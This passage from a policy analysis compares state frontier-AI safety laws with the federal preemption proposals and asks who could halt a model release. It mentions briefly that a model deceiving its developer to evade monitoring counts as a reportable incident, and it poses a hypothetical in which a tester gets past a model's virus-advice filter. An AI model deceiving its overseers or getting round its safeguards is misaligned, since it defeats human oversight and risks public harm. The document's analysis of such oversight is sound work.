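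Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a model available to outsiders, whether by selling access or publishing its files. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York and Illinois officials have to agree to it.

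Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from public-records laws. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Theft of a model's files counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a hostile government had copied its best model could therefore have no clear duty to report the theft as an incident if nobody had yet been harmed.

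Each year, officials in each state send legislators and the governor a summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents. The table shows where the three laws differ.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
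| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
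| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53 does not state when it takes effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the date as 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed the bill.

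The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and less for bigger ones. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

### No power to stop a release

None of the three laws requires the state's consent to a release or lets the state veto one. A developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials may have no chance to read it first. The model stays available if they do nothing, and the attorney general can sue for a fine if they find a violation. None of the three laws provides for a court order against a release, though an attorney general might seek one under an older statute, since the laws leave other legal remedies intact.

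New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. However, the statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law provides for officials to reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes.

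The strongest limit on a release may be one the developer wrote itself. Suppose its framework commits it to hold back any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Releasing such a model would break state law, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. But the developer can amend the framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the commitment, release the model and explain the change a month later. It would still have to summarise the model's risk assessment in the transparency report on the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

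New York nearly went further, as the RAISE bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 included a ban on unsafe releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that does not ban unsafe releases.

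Bargains like this are common in New York. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes afterwards. The promise is not legally binding, but no legislature has risked breaking one, and Hochul has obtained such changes to about one bill in seven. Her veto power gave her leverage over the contents of the RAISE Act, and the ban was dropped during the bargaining. Even a ban is weaker than a consent right, because the developer first judges whether its model is safe and the state can only challenge that judgement.

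### Auditors and private verifiers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

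The auditor examines whether the developer has published what it should, followed its framework and set up adequate internal controls. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer with a lax framework could pass it every year.

The Illinois law lets the developer choose its auditor. The auditor must be competent, which includes having access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. By contrast, two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 set up official recognition for AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

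The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the signed text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides which organisations qualify. It has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and decide how to suspend or remove an organisation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would also have created a state AI safety commission and allowed assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the signed law does neither.

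The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit as a sign of care but would not get immunity, and failing to meet a standard does not make the developer liable. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require anyone to publish a verifier's findings about a particular model.

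The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider auditing trade. From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the same agency, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check on the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors pay an annual fee, and members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

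Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, backed both bills in a letter to AB 1405's sponsor. Industry associations, including TechCA, had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

A serious worry about both laws is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the companies it checks. Developers will choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier known for leniency could win more business. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The working groups that help the Government Operations Agency choose its standards must also include engineers from rival AI companies, although AI safety experts will take part too.

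In reply, supporters can point to the rules on payment, the agency's power to remove verifiers, and AB 1405's protection for auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. These measures deal better with open corruption than with an auditor's wish to keep a client. AB 1405 also lost one of its stronger safeguards. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the signed version mentions only a ban during the audit.

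A verifier captured by the developers it audits could do limited harm for now, because no release depends on its approval. The danger would grow if a government required that approval before release. A state could then break the commercial tie between auditors and developers by choosing the auditors itself and charging developers for the cost, much as New York and Illinois already charge them for running the law.

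### Agreement by copying

The three legislatures reached similar rules without negotiating a common text. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York then replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's wording. The original bill covered only models with training compute costs above $100 million, and the amendments removed that test to match California's law.

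Illinois drew its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from California's law, and its 72-hour deadline, higher fines and filing requirement from New York's. Its filing clause matches New York's almost word for word, including the $1,000-a-day figure.

This way of agreeing avoids the bargaining costs that Buchanan and Tullock described, because no state needed another's consent. Illinois could add audits without asking California. A developer that operates in all three states can comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version of each rule, so one state can raise the standard for developers across the country. For example, a developer that sends Illinois a report within 72 hours can send it to California the same day, well inside the 15-day limit there.

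Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard in practice. Levi and colleagues instead see a growing "patchwork" of state AI laws. "Substantially harmonized" fits these three laws better, because where they differ, they add duties that don't contradict each other. A developer still has to deal with three sets of officials, forms and fees.

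California and New York officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for their state's own if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and following it satisfies the state requirement. A developer that breaks the federal rule after making this declaration also breaks state law. New York still requires developers to send the state a copy of each report.

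The Illinois version covers the whole act, but a federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's. The law requires officials to designate at least one qualifying rule but does not specify what they should do if none exists. In all three states, officials can stop accepting a federal rule that no longer meets the conditions. These clauses let a state choose whether to accept a federal standard. Congress is still debating preemption, which would impose one.

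State laws copied from one another can diverge as they are updated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering federal and international thresholds. If California's legislature raised the 10^26 threshold, New York and Illinois would keep theirs until their own legislatures acted. This arrangement is untidy, but it avoids Scharpf's joint-decision trap because no state can stop another from updating its law.

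Enforcement is also separate, because each attorney general can sue only under their own state's law. New York may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. The corresponding clauses in the California and Illinois laws list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies.

### What the states deny their cities

SB 53 also preempts local rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This is ceiling preemption, meaning that a city such as San Francisco, where several frontier developers have offices, cannot require more of them on this subject than the state does. The restriction is narrow and leaves in place older local rules and rules on other subjects, such as privacy or a city's own use of AI.

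The Illinois General Assembly went further and made the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". The clause is not limited to catastrophic risk, and it removes the home-rule power that larger cities such as Chicago would otherwise have to regulate these models. Chicago could presumably still refuse to buy a frontier model for its own offices, since that is not obviously regulation, but the law does not settle the point.

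California's politicians justify their laws partly by federal inaction. SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A Californian city that considered the state too weak on catastrophic risk could not respond in the same way. The state can defend this limit on grounds of subsidiarity, since few cities have the staff to assess a frontier developer and hundreds of local rulebooks would be hard to follow. But the same argument favours Washington over the states, so California would need to show why fifty state rulebooks are tolerable if several hundred local ones are not.

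New York's amended law has no clause on city rules and gives cities no role in enforcing it. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with witnesses from frontier developers and people who had recently left them (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). The council can question them in public, but if it tried to regulate the developers, they could argue in court that the state law preempts city regulation.

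## The dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration want the federal government to override state AI laws, roughly as California has overridden its cities. Congress could do this with a single statute, but it had not passed one by early December 2026. Federal officials have tried to restrain the states by other means, most of which have little legal force of their own.

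### Pressure without a statute

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the first attempt, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the House passed the measure, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. Courts would have had to apply the moratorium as express preemption. Because it included no federal standard to replace the state laws, it would have created the situation Scharpf considered worst, in which no level of government can act.

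President Donald Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous" from part of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The whole programme is worth $42.5 billion.

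An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. The task force can only sue, and a judge then decides whether the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The funding condition works faster, because a state can lose money before any court rules. It is also open to challenge, because the Supreme Court's main cases on conditional grants concern conditions that Congress set, and a president who adds his own needs some authority from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order.

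In February 2026 the White House tried to persuade Utah, a Republican state, not to pass HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia. The bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish safety plans, publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that children might use, and report safety incidents within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter did not legally prevent Utah from passing the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

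On 20 March the administration published a legislative framework, which has no force until Congress acts on it. The administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. Lennett reports that the administration also opposed creating a new federal body to make AI rules. The framework would therefore have taken power from the states without giving much of it to a federal regulator.

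xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Either suit could have led a court to block the law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

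On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, which courts can reject. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

None of these steps led a court to strike down a state AI law, yet Colorado weakened its law and Utah dropped its bill. It's hard to say how much federal pressure contributed, since both states also faced critics at home. But a legislature that expects a lawsuit or the loss of a grant may give way before a court has tested the federal government's legal position. There is then no judgment for the public to read or for other states to rely on as precedent.

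### The June draft and its three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they hoped both parties could accept. It would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

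According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced, for example, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It would also have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

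The line between development and deployment is not always clear. A state law that forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm regulates a deployed product, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply and could argue that the state is regulating development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

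Unusually, the draft's federal duties would have expired along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. If Congress did nothing for three years, the states would get their powers back and developers would lose the national standard they had wanted, so each side would have had a reason to resume negotiations. Fiefia still thought the period was far too long, and said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

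Trade unions and consumer groups attacked the draft, while two technology trade associations supported it. The Democrats who co-chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

### What Section 9(b) would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill seven weeks later. Section 9(b) of H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would forbid states and their cities to adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

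- Transparency: what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risks, including its safety framework and test results.
- Auditing: checks by outsiders on how a developer manages those risks, including any certificate or approval that a state might require before release.
- Incident reporting: what a developer must tell a government about safety and security incidents.

Savings clauses let states keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on the use and deployment of AI, protections for minors, and rules on their own governments' purchase and use of AI. However, states may not use the rules on use and deployment to impose substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

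The section is worded as a command to the states, like the sports-betting law in *Murphy*. A court would probably still uphold it, because the Supreme Court in *Murphy* accepted similar wording in an airline law that in effect gave rights to airlines.

As introduced, H.R. 9925 covers fewer state laws than the June draft did, but it would displace them permanently. Section 9 contains no time limit, and the sponsors' summary of all nine sections does not mention one. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules, also objects that the bill has no sunset. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but the bill's text has no such limit,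 so the three-year freeze therefore belongs to the June draft.

The least clear word in the clause is "new". It could refer to obligations that states create after the federal act becomes law, in which case California could go on enforcing SB 53. It could also refer to obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep any duty that Congress had copied. Or a court might give the word little weight, because the section bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the broadest reading, since it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. But judges start with the text of the statute and give a sponsor's summary less weight.

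Section 9 also covers many more companies than the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. If a state required a catastrophic-risk audit of a smaller model designed for biological research, Section 9(b) would override that requirement, even though the bill itself does not require that developer to undergo an audit.

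This gap could widen because the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. Each increase would release some developers from federal duties without returning them to state supervision.

According to *ICYMI*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal framework itself addresses. This change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to back the bill. The press release's description fits the transparency and auditing areas, but the incident-reporting area is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic, so a developer could cite it against a state law on reporting harm to hospital patients. ARI warned of this kind of spillover, which adding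 a few words to the bill would fix.

The timing is also a problem because preemption would apply at once, while large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. ARI expects the federal market in private auditors to take years to develop. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praising the bill but asking Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

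The federal rules would, however, be stricter in several ways than the state laws they displaced. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's files even if it harmed nobody. Officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which developers now write largely as they like. The biggest developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, whereas an Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal rules in court. Nearly all of this would be a gain for the 47 states with no frontier law.

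The case against Section 9(b) therefore rests mostly on what would happen if the federal rules later proved too weak. States could not add to them, and Congress would have to amend the law. The bill gives the Commerce Department emergency powers over dangerous models, but a state that disagreed with the department would have no comparable power.

### The same audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

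On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Suppose federal law requires one independent audit a year, as H.R. 9925 does for large developers, and a state has a different rule. The table shows the audits a developer in that state would have to undergo.

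| State rule | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | No federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit every six months | One a year | Two a year | Two a year |
| An audit every two years | One a year | One a year | One every two years |
| No audit rule | One a year | One a year | None |

A federal ceiling and a federal floor give the same result except where the state is stricter. A floor adds protection in the last two rows compared with no federal law, and removes none in the first. It gives developers less certainty than a ceiling does, because any state can add to the federal rule later.

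One strict state could also affect the whole country. Auditors examine a company's safety practices, and a developer has the same practices in every state, so an audit for Illinois benefits people in Ohio too. A single state's influence resembles the lone veto that Bostrom and colleagues described, although an overcautious state would do less harm, since a second audit costs money but does not stop a release. A state rule that required official approval before release would be more serious, and a federal floor would also allow it as "more protective."

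### Who decides which law is more protective

Two laws are easy to compare when they differ only in how often they require an audit, but most laws differ in several ways at once. Suppose a state requires an audit twice a year that checks only whether the developer follows its own framework, while federal law requires an annual audit that also checks whether the framework is adequate. Neither law is stricter on both frequency and scope.

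If the comparison goes provision by provision, the developer must meet the stricter version of each, which here means two audits a year, at least one of them covering adequacy. If the comparison covers the laws as a whole, somebody has to decide whether frequent but narrow audits protect people better than a broad annual one. More disclosure is not always safer, because requiring developers to publish details of a model's dangerous capabilities might help an attacker as well as help the public judge the company.

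Congress would have to choose who makes these judgements. If the statute names no one, judges will make them, probably when a developer sues to block a state law or raises preemption as a defence against a fine. Judges are independent of both governments but slow, and courts in different regions could reach different answers about the same state law. A state legislature would pass its law without knowing whether it was valid.

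The Commerce Department could decide faster and has more technical expertise. But it answers to the president, and Executive Order 14365 has already told it to list onerous state AI laws. If a federal floor let the department dismiss state laws as less protective, an administration hostile to those laws could use the floor much like a ceiling.

The states could also judge their own laws, subject to limited review. Under a similar arrangement in the Clean Air Act, California determines whether its car emissions standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to let California apply them only on a few listed grounds, such as that the determination was arbitrary. Under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, state officials already make the reverse judgment, deciding whether a federal rule is strict enough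 to replace their own. A similar arrangement under Trahan's floor would favor the states in doubtful cases. Developers would object to each state judging its own laws.

### The industry's case for one standard

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says it wants consistency more than preemption itself. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel in Washington on 1 December that state laws can impose conflicting duties. Some require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He said states may also define AI products differently, and small firms might withdraw from states where compliance costs too much.

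These are real problems, but H.R. 9925 would do little about them. Age verification falls under the bill's savings clause for laws protecting minors, and its federal duties apply to developers of the largest models. The three frontier laws that the bill does target add to one another's requirements without conflicting. The industry objects to them mainly because of duplicate paperwork and what other states might do next.

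CCIA's estimate of the cost is much larger. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster without state laws. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws are assumed to slow adoption and how much adoption is assumed to raise productivity and taxable income. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumed, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that both assumptions are CCIA's own.

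Wagener's estimate is also about preempting state AI laws in general. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most state AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. His estimate is therefore poor evidence for a bill limited to frontier audits, disclosure and incident reports, even if his assumptions are right.

Members of Congress who support preemption more often talk about China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should not regulate itself into falling behind through a "patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also prefers uniform safety standards to state-by-state rules. Both co-sponsored H.R. 9925. Their argument is strongest for rules that differ between states,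 but it is weakened by Congress's lack of a record of updating technology laws promptly.

OpenAI has promoted another route to uniformity, called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws to build a national standard from below. California, New York and Illinois have already partly done this by copying one another. The approach appeals to large developers because persuading a few big states to adopt a text they can accept may be easier than persuading Congress. But only a federal statute can guarantee uniformity, because no state is bound to keep to the common text. Illinois added compulsory audits, and the next state could add something that developers like much less.

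### Objections from advocates and state legislators

ARI accepts that Congress may preempt some state laws, but only in return for strong federal rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists conditions that a federal framework must meet first. Government must have the final say on safety standards, developers must pass meaningful tests before release, and independent checks must confirm that they comply. Officials also need a clear procedure for restricting a dangerous model. ARI argues that a law should preempt nothing unless it meets these conditions, and even then should displace only state rules on the functions Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and leave people's right to sue untouched.

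This proposal deals with the timing problem in H.R. 9925, because ARI wants states to keep their full authority until a strong framework is enacted and working. But it raises the same difficulty as a floor, since somebody must certify that the federal system has become strong enough. ARI and the technology industry would probably not agree on the date.

Alan Butler, executive director of EPIC, has argued since December 2025 that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws. He accepts that Congress can, but says it should match the strongest protections in state law. If federal law were that strong, he argued at the December panel, ordinary conflict preemption could deal with the remaining contradictions. His position would give companies much of the consistency they ask for, but would apply the strictest state rules nationwide.

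State legislators of both parties defend their role on more practical grounds. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on, and the June draft supports his point, since it borrowed heavily from the three frontier laws. He co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, partly to keep state laws from diverging. Opposing the White House does not seem to have hurt him at home. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce his bill.

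Fiefia's position is closer to Trahan's than the argument over preemption suggests. He would have states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, a division similar to the one in H.R. 9925. But his own HB 286 dealt largely with frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports, which suggests he thinks states should fill in for Congress until it has put something in place.

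Polls provide little evidence of which level of government Americans want to regulate AI. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 found that 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Those respondents could want more regulation from Congress, their state or both, so advocates of a federal ceiling and of a federal floor can each cite the figure. An NBC exit poll in November found that AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters, which is evidence of concern but not of a preference between levels of government.

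### After the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections weakened the case in Congress for a federal ceiling on state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, some of which may now pass AI laws.

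Trahan published her floor about two weeks after the vote. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing. He accepts that federal rules may displace state ones but would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

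Democrats cannot pass a floor alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill, and his administration has spent a year attacking state laws that a floor would protect. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, about 30 more than Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, about 11 more than they have. Republicans cannot pass a ceiling alone either. A new law must suit what Tsebelis calls veto players, which here are the Democratic leadership, some Senate Republicans and, in practice, the president. Few versions of preemption would satisfy all of them.

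The deadlock favours the states, because their laws remain valid until Congress or a court displaces them. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The longer there is no federal statute, the more time developers have to build their compliance systems around state rules, which may make a federal floor cheaper for them to accept.

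## Who could halt a release under the federal proposals

The preemption fight is over which government writes the rules for frontier developers. Even strict rules on audits and disclosure can leave nobody able to stop a particular model. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees large developers and safety advocates already agreeing on disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. He did not list a power to halt a release, but Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for one.

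Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in three weeks. In final tests, the model gave useful advice on making a dangerous virus. The developer added a filter, but an outside tester got around it. The developer and the tester now disagree about whether a second filter has solved the problem.

### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

Today the developer could release the model on schedule. According to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers work with CAISI by agreement on evaluations before release. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, from early June 2026, also relies on voluntary reviews. The developer could decline a review, or accept one and launch before it ended.

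On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor could object to a release, but the company would still decide. Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton would need authority from a statute to block a model, because the title alone does not give him that power.

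Informal pressure may matter more than either document. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 framework for federal law, claims that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. ARI does not name the releases or explain how officials prevented them. If the claim is right, a phone call from a federal official might postpone the launch in the example, leaving no decision for the public to read or a court to review.

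### OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluation

OpenAI wants Congress to require that the most capable models be evaluated before release. CAISI would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". In the example, CAISI might confirm that the filter fails and advise a delay. The developer could still launch if it published the findings and its response to them.

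Publication would put some pressure on the developer. A company that launched a model just after a federal agency found its virus filter inadequate would worry its customers and weaken its position in any later lawsuit. OpenAI also wants penalties for companies that neglect their safety obligations and opposes blanket protection from liability. But these consequences would all come after the release.

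The law would set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This protects developers if CAISI cannot keep up, a real possibility for a new agency, and OpenAI would introduce the duty only once CAISI had enough expertise. However, a government that disliked the evaluations could weaken them by underfunding CAISI. The June discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. A statute would also need to suspend the deadline when a developer was slow to hand over its model, which OpenAI does not mention.

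The blueprint also gives developers a reason to wait, because federal agencies would not use a frontier system without a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that launched after a missed evaluation deadline might therefore lose government customers until an evaluator finished the work.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter process in 2025. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the law barred sales until testing was complete, delays at the department could hold up a release.

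OpenAI argues in the same blueprint that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. CAISI's findings would help elected officials decide that pace, but the company would still decide whether to release the model in the example. Because the findings would not be binding, a court would have little to review. OpenAI gives states and cities no part in the evaluation and wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

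### Verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model's release only by issuing an emergency order. The first warning would probably come from an independent verification organisation. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits of its models outweighed the risk.

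If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to judge the reply. In the example, this exchange could take up all three weeks before the launch, and the bill does not require the developer to wait for it to finish. The bill also does not fine a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the department's regulations could require some corrections.

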